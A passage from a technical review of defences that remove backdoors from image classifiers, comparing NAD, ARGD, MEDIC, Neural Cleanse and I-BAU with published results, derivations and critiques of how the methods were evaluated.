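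The last row of the table, where NAD did worse than fine-tuning, comes from a test of how the attacker's training affects the repair. Xu and colleagues applied BackdoorBench's repair settings to their own models, trained on the poisoned data for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. They then trained three new models with BackdoorBench's attack settings, 100 epochs at 0.01, and both methods worked, with ASRs of 2.0% after fine-tuning and 2.4% after NAD. With 40 epochs at 0.01, the ASR was 13.2% after fine-tuning and 44.3% after NAD. The trigger, the type of network and the repair settings were the same throughout.

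The attacker's learning-rate schedule also affects whether these defenses work. BackdoorBench normally lowers the rate gradually during the attack on BadNets models. When Xu and colleagues kept it constant, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the backdoor in a total of 15 of 33 runs, down from all 33 before. A defender who downloads a model usually doesn't know which schedule the attacker used.

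An experimental mistake can also make fine-tuning look better than it is. Xu and colleagues found that their code had given the defender exactly the images that the attacker had poisoned, with the correct labels restored. After they drew the clean set independently, successful removals by fine-tuning and fine-pruning fell from 47 to 37 out of 48.

### Four backdoors that survived

The most damaging result for NAD comes from Xu and colleagues, who used BackdoorBench's code to run fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on CIFAR-10 models with 10% poisoned data. All three methods removed BadNets from all 11 models. They then ran the same three methods on 23 models with other backdoors, eight with Blended and five each with Refool, LF and FTrojanNN. LF adds a smooth, low-frequency pattern to the image, and FTrojanNN also places its trigger in the image's frequencies. Only one of these 69 runs removed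 the backdoor.

The 5% threshold makes the count look slightly worse than it is. Fine-pruning left an average ASR of 13.0% on Blended, so most of the backdoor was gone even though every run counted as a failure. NAD clearly failed, with an ASR of 67.6%. That was 20 points lower than fine-tuning, so the attention maps did help, but not nearly enough. The backdoor could be removed, since ANP succeeded on six of the same eight models, although its threshold was chosen using the real trigger.

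In the original tests, NAD had left only 4.04% on Blended and 3.18% on Refool. The two sets of experiments differed in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, BackdoorBench |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-16-1, about 200,000 weights | PreAct-ResNet-18, about 11 million |
| Repair | 10 epochs, learning rate from 0.1 | 100 epochs, learning rate 0.01 |
| Weight β of the maps | Set for each attack | The benchmark's setting |
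| Images | CIFAR-10 for Blended, road signs for Refool | CIFAR-10 for both |
| Poisoned share | 5% to 10% | 10% |

All of these settings changed together, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. The learning rate is a strong candidate, since fine-tuning went from failing completely to succeeding completely when the rate was raised from 0.01 to 0.05 in the experiment with 14 models. The teacher is another candidate, and it is linked to the learning rate. If fine-tuning at BackdoorBench's settings leaves 87.5% of the Blended attack working, a teacher made in a similar way probably still has most of the backdoor. The BadNets results fit this explanation, since fine-tuning and NAD both worked there.

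NAD also failed in another public toolkit, BackdoorBox. Xu and colleagues ran the toolkit's version on ten WaNet models and ten BadNets models, half of them attacked with a learning rate that never fell. It removed none of the 20 backdoors. The failure on BadNets suggests that the problem is not limited to unusual triggers.

### When the repair ruins the model

In earlier tests by Zeng and colleagues, NAD usually stopped the trigger but often destroyed the classifier as well. They used a small VGG network, an older and simpler design than a ResNet, and poisoned 20% of the training data. The defender had 5,000 clean images. Before repair, accuracy was about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 97% to 98% on the GTSRB road signs. After NAD, the results in percent were:

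| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.72 | 11.66 | 15.19 | 9.08 |
| Blended | 77.48 | 13.02 | 47.71 | 18.48 |
| Invisible, few pixels changed | 65.08 | 7.22 | 17.41 | 1.20 |
| Invisible, small overall change | 43.18 | 12.56 | 15.50 | 1.16 |
| Smooth (the same kind of trigger as LF) | 77.22 | 54.38 | 10.06 | 0.70 |
| Trojan square | 51.86 | 7.84 | 23.31 | 14.68 |
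| Trojan watermark | 56.84 | 0.82 | 11.16 | 13.62 |

The low ASRs on road signs mean little, because the network then recognises only 10% of ordinary signs and is no longer usable. On CIFAR-10, NAD repaired the network reasonably well only against BadNets and Blended. It did better on a harder task, a CIFAR-10 model with seven triggers for seven different classes, where it lowered the average ASR from 98.37% to 10.93% and kept 77.38% accuracy. None of the other five existing defences in the comparison matched that result.

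Zeng and colleagues attribute the road-sign results to augmentation. NAD's published code flips images at random, which is harmless for a photograph of a cat but can turn a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign. This probably did some damage, but it can't easily explain a loss of 50 to 88 points, because only a few pairs of signs are mirror images of each other and about half of the training images would still have been the right way round. Li and colleagues also used GTSRB, for Refool, and their average loss over six attacks was 2.66 points, which is too small to include a collapse of this size.

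Flipping can't explain the losses on CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues repeated the Trojan watermark test with less poison but the same augmentation, and NAD's accuracy rose from 56.84% with 20% poison to 79.74% with 5%. With 0.5% poison, accuracy was 80.92%, although 28.6% of the attacks still succeeded. With 20% poison, cutting the clean data to 2,500 images lowered accuracy to 46.8%, and cutting it to 100 lowered it to 36.14%.

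A more likely explanation is the weight β. Zeng and colleagues kept the original settings, although Li and colleagues had chosen β separately for each attack and on a different network. Too large a β stops the trigger but ruins accuracy, which is the pattern in most rows of the table. A defender would notice the collapse in accuracy on clean images and could lower β, so these figures probably understate what careful use of NAD can achieve. They also show that NAD's settings do not carry over to a new network or dataset. The comparison with I-BAU was also uneven, because Zeng and colleagues reported their own method's CIFAR-10 results at a stopping point chosen to match the accuracy of the best rival.

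### Matching relations between layers

Attention Relation Graph Distillation (ARGD), by Xia and colleagues, keeps NAD's fine-tuned teacher but compares more than pairs of maps at the same depth. They argue that NAD ignores how a network's attention changes from one layer to another. ARGD treats the attention map $T^i$ at each depth $i$ as a node in a graph and connects every pair of nodes. The value of each connection is the distance between the two maps after ARGD has resized them to the same dimensions, an operation written $\Gamma$:

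$$E^{ij}=\left\|\Gamma(T^i)-\Gamma(T^j)\right\|_2$$

The student then minimises its classification error plus three terms. The node term is NAD's distance between maps at the same depth, averaged over the depths. The edge term compares the connections in the two networks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}}=\frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left(E^{ij}_{\text{teacher}}-E^{ij}_{\text{student}}\right)^2$$

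where $k$ is the number of maps. If the teacher's early and late maps are 2 units apart and the student's are 5 units apart, that pair adds 9 to the sum. The embedding term compares each student map with the teacher's maps at every depth, and gives more weight to pairs that a small learned component judges to be related. The edge and embedding terms use the maps without dividing them by their length, so the strength of the activations counts as well as their pattern. The total loss has no β to tune.

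On the six attacks from NAD's original tests, ARGD lowered the average ASR to 2.41%, compared with 5.70% for NAD, and its accuracy was 1.3 points higher. The largest improvement was on SIG, from 11.78% to 1.83%. The 2.41% average is close to the roughly 2.2% expected of a network with this accuracy and no backdoor.

However, plain fine-tuning already brought the ASR down to 6.29% in these tests, so they provide little evidence about backdoors that fine-tuning barely weakens, like BackdoorBench's Blended. ARGD assumes that the relations between the fine-tuned teacher's layers are unaffected by the backdoor, so a teacher that still has the backdoor is as much of a problem for ARGD as for NAD.

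### Cloning into a new network

MEDIC does not need a fine-tuned teacher. It uses the backdoored model as the teacher, and the student is a new network with the same architecture and random initial weights. The student therefore starts without a backdoor, and the aim is to copy the teacher's useful behaviour without copying the backdoor.

Training on a small clean set alone would give a poor classifier, so MEDIC also makes the student reproduce the activations of individual neurons. For a clean image $x$, let $f_i^*(x)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in the backdoored model and $f_i^c(x)$ that of the same neuron in the clone. The cloning loss is

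$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i w_i(x)\left(\frac{f_i^*(x)-f_i^c(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the neuron's usual spread of activation and $w_i(x)$ is its importance for that image. The importance combines two scores between 0 and 1. One is high when the neuron's activation is far from its average, and the other is high when a change in the neuron would strongly affect the classification. MEDIC multiplies the scores and takes the square root. A neuron with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 gets a weight of 0.4, and a neuron with a zero on either score gets no weight at all.

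On a clean image, a neuron that mainly serves the backdoor should stay near its average and have little effect on the answer, so the clone doesn't need to reproduce it. If a neuron serves both the backdoor and ordinary recognition, the clone copies the neuron's behavior on clean images. This is an advantage over pruning, which has to keep or remove the whole neuron. The hardest case is a trigger built from features of ordinary classes, because recognizing clean images then uses the same neurons.

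Xu, Tao and colleagues tested nine kinds of backdoor and reduced the attack success rate to 8.5% on average, while clean accuracy fell by about 2%. This was about 25% better than the existing methods they compared, and a repair usually took 15 minutes. Without the importance weights, the average attack success rate was 36%.

That 36% also bears on NAD, because the clone started without a backdoor and trained only on clean images, yet it acquired much of the backdoor when it had to match all neurons equally. Li and colleagues had similarly found that matching raw activations channel by channel left BadNets almost intact. Matching a backdoored network too closely can preserve the backdoor, and both attention maps and importance weights loosen the match. An attention map discards information about which channel was active, while MEDIC keeps the channels and uses the weights to select which ones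 to copy.

Xu, Tao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for cloning. For a simplified two-layer network, they derive a smaller upper bound on test error for a clone than for a network trained from scratch or by ordinary distillation. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, but their measurements are consistent with the theory. On a CIFAR-10 model with a clean-label backdoor, cloning with 2% of the data kept nearly all of the accuracy, while the other two approaches lost a noticeable amount.

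### Guidance from an outside model

Another way to avoid a contaminated teacher is to use a model from a different source. CGD, a 2025 method, relies on CLIP, a public network trained on images and their captions. CLIP separates suspicious training images from the rest, and CGD then fine-tunes the classifier for ten epochs on the images it keeps. CGD's developers reported that accuracy on a WaNet model improved by 3.4%, but when Xu and colleagues re-ran the method, about two-thirds of the gain also appeared on a model that had never had a backdoor. CGD also needs the attacker's training data, which someone who only downloaded the finished model does not have.

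## Unlearning one generated trigger that fits every input

A defender who knew the trigger could put it on clean images, keep the correct labels and train the network to ignore it. Adversarial unlearning does the same with a substitute trigger, which the defender generates from the backdoored model. Older methods first reconstruct a trigger and then retrain on it. I-BAU alternates between the two steps without requiring the defender to guess the target class.

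### Reconstructing a trigger for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a search based on the size of the trigger. Making a healthy network assign every picture to one class requires changing a large part of each picture, but in a backdoored network a small patch is enough if that class is the attacker's target. For each class, Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest change that sends all pictures to that class, and it treats an unusually small result as a sign of a backdoor.

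The change consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each position of the image. The altered image is

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

so a mask value of 1 replaces the pixel and a value of 0 leaves it alone. For a candidate class $t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(t,f(x'))\big]+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The first term is the network's loss with $t$ as the correct label, and the second is the total size of the mask. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the final trigger makes the network classify more than 99% of the clean images as $t$.

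An outlier test then divides each mask size's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median of all these distances. The result is the class's anomaly index. A class is suspicious if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Suppose ten classes have mask sizes of 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75. The median is 61 and the median distance from it is 5.5, so the class with size 12 has an index of 49 / 8.15, or about 6. No other class has an index above 1.8.

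To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training data, put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of these images without changing the labels, and trained the network for one epoch. They also retrained with the real trigger and with clean images alone. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Backdoored model | Before | Clean images only | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger |
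|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, BadNets | 99.90 | 93.37 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 97.40 | 95.69 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| YouTube faces, BadNets | 97.20 | 95.10 | 6.70 | 0.00 |
| PubFig faces, BadNets | 97.03 | 93.30 | 6.09 | 1.41 |
| Faces, Trojan square | 99.90 | 10.91 | 3.70 | 0.00 |
| Faces, Trojan watermark | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the four BadNets models, training with the reconstructed trigger accounted for nearly all of the backdoor removal. The two Trojan models are much weaker evidence of the trigger's effect, because training on clean images had already removed most or all of the backdoor. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points, on traffic signs.

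The reconstructed triggers differed from the real ones. For BadNets, they had the right location and roughly the right shape, but some pixels were missing or the wrong colour. For the Trojan square, the reconstruction was in a different part of the image and had a mask size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger. Retraining on this reconstruction still worked, but pruning based on it did not. After Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger, that trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, while the real one still succeeded 87.3% of the time. Testing the pruned network with only the reconstructed trigger would therefore have made the backdoor seem almost gone.

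Neural Cleanse also depends on the trigger being a small patch. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the patch beyond 14 × 14 pixels on 32 × 32 traffic sign images, the target class no longer stood out. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the method fails even on some local triggers, because its reconstructions are scattered and too large. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues add that such reconstruction methods look for a fixed pixel pattern and so miss triggers such as a change of artistic style.

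### When many classes are targets

The outlier test relies on most classes not being targets. Suppose seven of ten classes are targets, and the mask sizes are 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 58, 62 and 66. The median is 14.5, a typical size for a backdoor mask, so the smallest mask has an anomaly index of only 0.9. The three healthy classes are the outliers, but the test doesn't flag them because their masks are large.

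Wang and colleagues found this limit in their experiments, where their test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes were targets. On digits, it could handle at most 3 targets among the 10 classes. However, the search still found the triggers. When all 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, they skipped the test and retrained the network on the reconstructed triggers for every class, which reduced the average ASR to 2.83%.

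Skipping the test does not help against an all-to-all attack, in which one trigger makes the network label each picture as the next class in the list. The network labels cats as deer and deer as dogs, so the backdoor contains no pattern that sends every picture to the same class. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Neural Cleanse lowered the success rate of such an attack on CIFAR-10 only from 85.02% to 82.88%.

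Wang and colleagues suggested searching separately for each pair of source and target classes, and this worked on a digit model whose backdoor affected one such pair. But it requires 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for 43. Even the ordinary search, which runs once per class, took more than five hours on a network that recognises 1,283 people, at about 15 seconds per class. Stopping early on unpromising classes reduced this to 1.3 hours.

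### The minimax objective

I-BAU avoids the target class altogether. Instead of looking for a perturbation that leads to one particular answer, it looks for one that leads to wrong answers of any kind. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $\delta$ a perturbation with the same dimensions as an image, and $(x_i,y_i)$ the $n$ clean images and their labels. The defender solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le C}\;H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

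where $L$ is the classification loss and $C$ limits the size of the perturbation. The inner maximisation generates a trigger, and the outer minimisation trains the network to give the correct labels despite it. If the loss is low at the true maximum, no perturbation within the limit can cause many errors on the clean set. This would include the attacker's trigger, even if the defender never reconstructed it.

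Neural Cleanse solves a version of the same problem, but it finishes generating triggers before retraining begins. I-BAU generates a new trigger after every update, using the partly repaired network. The difference matters when a model has several triggers. Wang and colleagues planted nine patches in different positions, all for the same target class, and one run of Neural Cleanse removed only one of them. After three runs, every patch succeeded less than 5% of the time.

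The objective closely resembles ordinary adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes in their inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that problem as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. Here the maximum is inside the average, so every image gets its own worst perturbation. In I-BAU the maximum is outside, and all images share one. The following losses for two images and three perturbations show the difference:

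| | A | B | C | Worst for this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Image 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Ordinary adversarial training uses A for the first image and B for the second, with an average loss of 4. I-BAU uses C for both images, with an average loss of 3. A fixed backdoor trigger resembles C because it works on nearly every image.

The average of the separate maxima is never smaller than the shared maximum, so a network that resists per-image perturbations also resists shared ones of the same size. However, training against per-image perturbations reduces clean accuracy more. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, without backdoors. Perturbations could change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 levels.

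| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Against per-image perturbations | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Against one shared perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% |

Training against a shared perturbation was better on both measures. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) likewise reports that per-image training works surprisingly well against shared perturbations but reduces accuracy more than necessary.

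Backdoor removal needs much larger perturbations than these. Zeng and colleagues set $C=10$ for images with colour values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of this size changes each value by about 0.18, or 46 of 255 levels. Shafahi and colleagues point out that per-image adversarial training does not work well with such large perturbations.

A shared perturbation can only approximate most triggers, even simple ones. To turn a pixel grey, the defender has to add 0.5 if the pixel is black and subtract 0.5 if it is white. Neural Cleanse's mask can represent this replacement exactly. I-BAU uses a shared perturbation, so it relies on the network reacting to the approximation in much the same way as to the real trigger.

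### Deriving the implicit hypergradient

Adversarial training usually alternates between searching for the worst perturbation and updating the weights with that perturbation held fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies holding it fixed if the search finds the exact maximum and only one perturbation reaches it. In that case, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the fixed perturbation equals the gradient of the maximum loss, so the defender can ignore how the worst perturbation would change with the weights.

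The theorem requires an exact maximum, which is a real problem because in practice the search stops after a few steps and rarely reaches it. Zeng and colleagues also object that the theorem requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. That objection is too strong, since the general form of the theorem does not require convexity.

I-BAU tries to correct for the incomplete search. Let $\delta(\theta)$ be the perturbation that the search returns for weights $\theta$, and let $\psi(\theta)=H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$ be the resulting loss. A change in the weights affects this loss directly and also through the perturbation. By the chain rule,

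$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta H}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The direct term is easy to compute. The difficulty lies in $d\delta/d\theta$, which describes how the generated trigger shifts when the weights change. To find it, Zeng and colleagues assume that the search ends at a stationary point, where a small change in the perturbation no longer affects the loss:

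$$\nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)=0$$

If this holds for all weights near $\theta$, both sides can be differentiated with respect to $\theta$:

$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\,\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}+\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H$$

Here $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H$ holds the second derivatives with respect to the perturbation and must be invertible, and $\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H$ holds the mixed second derivatives. Substituting the result into the chain rule gives the implicit hypergradient:

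$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta H-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H\big)^{\!\top}\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla_\delta H$$

At an exact maximum inside the norm limit, $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero and the indirect term vanishes. The term matters only when the search has stopped short of a stationary point, which violates the assumption behind the formula. Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by analogy with second-order optimisation, which tolerates inaccurate second derivatives.

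### A worked example

Take a single weight, a single perturbation value and the loss

$$H=\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$$

For a fixed $\theta$, the loss is highest at $\delta=\theta$, where it equals $\theta^2/2$. The gradient of this maximum with respect to $\theta$ is therefore $\theta$, or 2 when $\theta=2$.

Suppose the search stops early, at $\delta=1$. The direct gradient is $\partial H/\partial\theta=\delta=1$, half the true value. The indirect term is the product of $\partial H/\partial\delta$ and $d\delta/d\theta$. The first factor is $\theta-\delta=1$. The second derivative with respect to $\delta$ is −1 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the formula gives $d\delta/d\theta=-(-1)^{-1}\cdot1=1$, and the indirect term is 1. The sum is 2, the gradient at the true maximum.

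The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic in $\delta$. It has the same effect as taking one Newton step, which reaches the maximum of a quadratic, and then computing the direct gradient there. With other losses, the step can miss the maximum. The table adds a second loss, $\theta\delta-\delta^4/4$ at $\theta=8$, whose maximum is at $\delta=2$.

| Loss and search | δ reached | Direct | Indirect | Sum | True gradient |
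|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, full search | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Quadratic, early stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Quadratic, limit of 1 on δ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth power, early stop | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Fourth power, later stop | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 2.02 | 2 |

With the fourth-power loss, the correction helps if the search is close to the maximum. If the search stops at $\delta=1$, the correction overshoots, and the sum of the direct term and the correction is further from the true gradient than the direct term alone.

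The norm limit causes a different error. If $\delta$ may not exceed 1, the best allowed perturbation in the quadratic example is exactly 1. It stays there when $\theta$ changes slightly, so the indirect term should be zero, but the formula still gives 1. This could matter in practice because larger perturbations usually cause more errors, which pushes the search towards the limit. A larger norm limit makes the search less likely to reach it, but the range of valid pixel values also limits the perturbation.

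### The algorithm

Each round of I-BAU has four steps:

1. Set the perturbation to zero.
2. Add it to the clean images and change it by gradient ascent for several steps to increase the average loss, keeping it within the norm limit.
3. Compute the direct gradient for the weights and approximate the indirect one.
4. Update the weights using the sum of the two.

The matrices in the formula are too large to handle directly. For CIFAR-10, $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H$ is 3,072 by 3,072, and $d\delta/d\theta$ has 3,072 rows and a column for every weight in the network. I-BAU therefore uses an iterative solver, which improves a rough solution step by step. The solver needs only the products of these matrices with vectors, which standard deep-learning software can compute without building the matrices.

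Zeng and colleagues used five solver steps per round. The example in their public code, *I-BAU*, also uses five, over three rounds, while BackdoorBench's *defense.i_bau* defaults to ten rounds and ten solver steps. Memory use does not grow with the number of search steps because the formula depends only on the final perturbation.

To test stability, Zeng and colleagues used a simpler form of adversarial training 20 times to repair a BadNets model on CIFAR-10, and compared the results with I-BAU's. The simpler method reduced the ASR slowly and erratically, and its results varied greatly between runs. I-BAU could stop the attack in a single round and reduced the ASR more smoothly.

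The two methods also generated their perturbations differently, so this comparison does not isolate the value of the indirect term. The simpler method used an older algorithm that finds a perturbation for each image and adds them together, and these can partly cancel out. Shafahi and colleagues had already replaced that algorithm with gradient ascent on a single shared perturbation. A fairer control would be I-BAU with the indirect term removed.

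Shafahi and colleagues also found a weakness in maximising an average loss. The loss on one image has no upper bound, so a perturbation can raise the average by making the network extremely wrong about a few images. They capped the loss per image to favour perturbations that fool the network on many images. I-BAU's objective has no such cap, but a working trigger should still produce a high average loss because it fools the network on nearly every image.

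### What the theorems guarantee

Zeng and colleagues prove one theorem about the accuracy of the hypergradient and two about how well the repair carries over to new images.

The first theorem bounds the difference between the computed hypergradient and the one at the point a complete search would reach. The bound shrinks as the number of search steps grows. The theorem does not show that the updates remove the backdoor, or even that they lead to a low loss.

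The theorem's assumptions also fit the problem poorly. It requires the loss to be strongly convex in the perturbation, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. This suits a search for a minimum, but I-BAU searches for a maximum. The proof would need the loss to be strongly concave instead, curving downwards in every direction from a single peak. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition either. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from many random points around the same image, they found many maxima that were far apart but had similar losses. They studied perturbations made for individual images, but there is no obvious reason to expect a single peak for shared ones.

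For linear classifiers, the second theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\xi$ over the choice of clean images,

$$\Pr\big[\text{error on }x+\delta\big]\le\hat R_\gamma+\frac{2C_\theta(\chi+C)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the chance that the model misclassifies a new image carrying the perturbation. On the right, $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of clean-set images that, with the perturbation added, the model misclassifies or gets right only by a margin below $\gamma$. $C_\theta$ limits the size of the weights, and $\chi$ limits the size of the images. The third theorem gives a similar but more complicated bound for neural networks.

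These bounds support using a shared perturbation. The corresponding bound for per-image perturbations has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in its second term, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. For CIFAR-10, this factor is about 55. A shared perturbation adds only one set of $d$ values to the problem, however many images there are, so the network can learn to resist it from fewer images.

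The guarantees are weak for small clean sets. At 95% confidence, the last term alone adds 5 percentage points to the error bound with 5,000 images and 37 points with 100 images. The method's success with 100 images is therefore an experimental finding that the theorems do not explain.

Zeng and colleagues checked the third theorem by measuring the gap between training and test errors on images with the real trigger. The gap shrank from 1.67 points with 500 clean images to 0.35 with 5,000, which is consistent with the theorem. They also report smaller gaps in wider networks and count this as further support, but this result does not confirm the bound, which grows with width if everything else stays the same.

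None of the theorems shows that I-BAU has found the attacker's trigger. The second and third relate errors on new images to errors on the clean set under the same perturbation, but the defender cannot measure those errors for the attacker's trigger. A low loss under the generated perturbation guarantees a low loss under the attacker's trigger only if the search has found the true maximum and the attacker's trigger is within the norm limit. Gradient ascent might stop at a different weakness of the network, and training would then fix that weakness and leave the backdoor in place.

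Zeng and colleagues tested how the limit on the generated trigger's norm affects I-BAU by repairing a traffic-sign model whose Trojan watermark had a norm of 8.7. I-BAU worked well with limits of 10 and 20, both above the watermark's norm, and with no limit at all. The larger limits had little effect on clean accuracy. They recommend a large limit because the defender does not know the size of the real trigger.

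### The original tests

Zeng and colleagues presented I-BAU at the ICLR conference in 2022. Researchers still test new attacks against it and Neural Cleanse, as in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025).

The main tests are the same ones in which NAD often ruined the classifier. The other defences included two further methods that reconstruct triggers: TABOR, which searches class by class like Neural Cleanse, and DeepInspect, which trains a generator network to produce the triggers. Before repair, the single-target attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. The ASRs after repair, in percent, were:

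| Attack | CIFAR-10: Neural Cleanse | CIFAR-10: TABOR | CIFAR-10: I-BAU | GTSRB: TABOR | GTSRB: I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.76 | 8.12 | 12.30 | 4.16 | 3.32 |
| Blended | 33.96 | 21.26 | 12.96 | 33.32 | 5.01 |
| Invisible, few pixels changed | 8.78 | 8.16 | 9.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Invisible, small overall change | 8.08 | 11.64 | 7.48 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Smooth | 46.88 | 45.94 | 18.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
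| Trojan square | 8.02 | 7.06 | 9.82 | 5.70 | 5.11 |
| Trojan watermark | 6.02 | 49.26 | 3.42 | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| All-to-all | 82.88 | no trigger found | 10.46 | 47.07 | 0.04 |

I-BAU's main advantage was consistency. It brought every attack's success rate below 20%, while Neural Cleanse and TABOR did slightly better on several CIFAR-10 attacks but failed on others. Fine-pruning did better than I-BAU on the smooth trigger, reducing the success rate to 9.44%, but failed against the other CIFAR-10 attacks.

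The CIFAR-10 figures need some caution because they were measured at the point where I-BAU's accuracy matched that of the most effective competing defense. Matching makes the comparison fairer, since a longer repair usually removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy further. A real defender, however, has no such reference point. I-BAU had lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points on the single-target attacks and by 6 points on the all-to-all attack. A network with this accuracy and no backdoor would have an ASR of about 2%, so most of the CIFAR-10 models probably still responded to the trigger to some extent.

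The traffic-sign results are clearer. After 100 rounds of I-BAU, ASR was at most 5.11%, and accuracy had risen on every model, to between 97.75% and 99.44%. The rise probably came from the 5,000 extra clean images, since fine-pruning also raised accuracy.

In the CIFAR-10 model with seven triggers, seven of the ten classes were targets. Neural Cleanse found no trigger, and TABOR left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 40.68%. I-BAU reduced the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, but accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. These results are from the point where I-BAU's accuracy matched NAD's, and NAD's average ASR was slightly lower. I-BAU needed more than 200 rounds to remove all seven backdoors. The two Trojan backdoors disappeared early, possibly because the attacker had optimised their triggers to activate the network strongly, which also makes them easier for gradient ascent to find.

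On traffic signs, only seven of the 43 classes were targets. DeepInspect reduced the average ASR to 7.21%, compared with 30.37% on CIFAR-10, and kept 99.33% accuracy. I-BAU reduced it to 4.18% and kept 99.09% accuracy. These results support the explanation that older methods fail when most classes are targets, but they also mean that I-BAU's advantage is much smaller when most classes are not targets.

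**Small clean sets.** Zeng and colleagues reduced the number of clean images for the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10. The model started with 84.92% accuracy and a 99.96% ASR.

| Clean images | Neural Cleanse: accuracy | Neural Cleanse: ASR | I-BAU: accuracy | I-BAU: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 78.39% | 6.53% | 82.21% | 6.96% |
| 500 | 78.24% | 25.66% | 80.07% | 5.20% |
| 100 | 84.10% | 99.92% | 76.9% | 4.00% |

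With 100 images, Neural Cleanse left the backdoor intact. DeepInspect reduced the ASR even further than I-BAU did, to 1.12%, but left the model with only 69.51% accuracy. I-BAU was the best compromise, though it lowered accuracy by 8 points. The test covers only one backdoor, which I-BAU finds easily, so it does not show that 100 images are enough in general.

I-BAU still removed the same backdoor when the attacker poisoned less of the data. With 0.5% poisoned, it left an ASR of 13.08%, about the same as Neural Cleanse's 12.9%.

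**Run time.** I-BAU took an average of 6.82 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.84 seconds on traffic signs to bring the ASR of single-target attacks below 20%. Neural Cleanse took 385 and 1,865 seconds. The fastest alternatives were fine-pruning on CIFAR-10, at 45 seconds, and NAD on traffic signs, at 79 seconds. I-BAU was about seven times faster than its closest rival on CIFAR-10 and ten times faster on traffic signs, although the paper's abstract claims more than 13 times. A real defender cannot measure the ASR, so they would not know when to stop.

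Zeng and colleagues also report that the same experiments took more rounds on two other models of graphics card, and they recommend using the same card they did to reproduce the exact results. This suggests that small numerical variations can affect how the repair proceeds.

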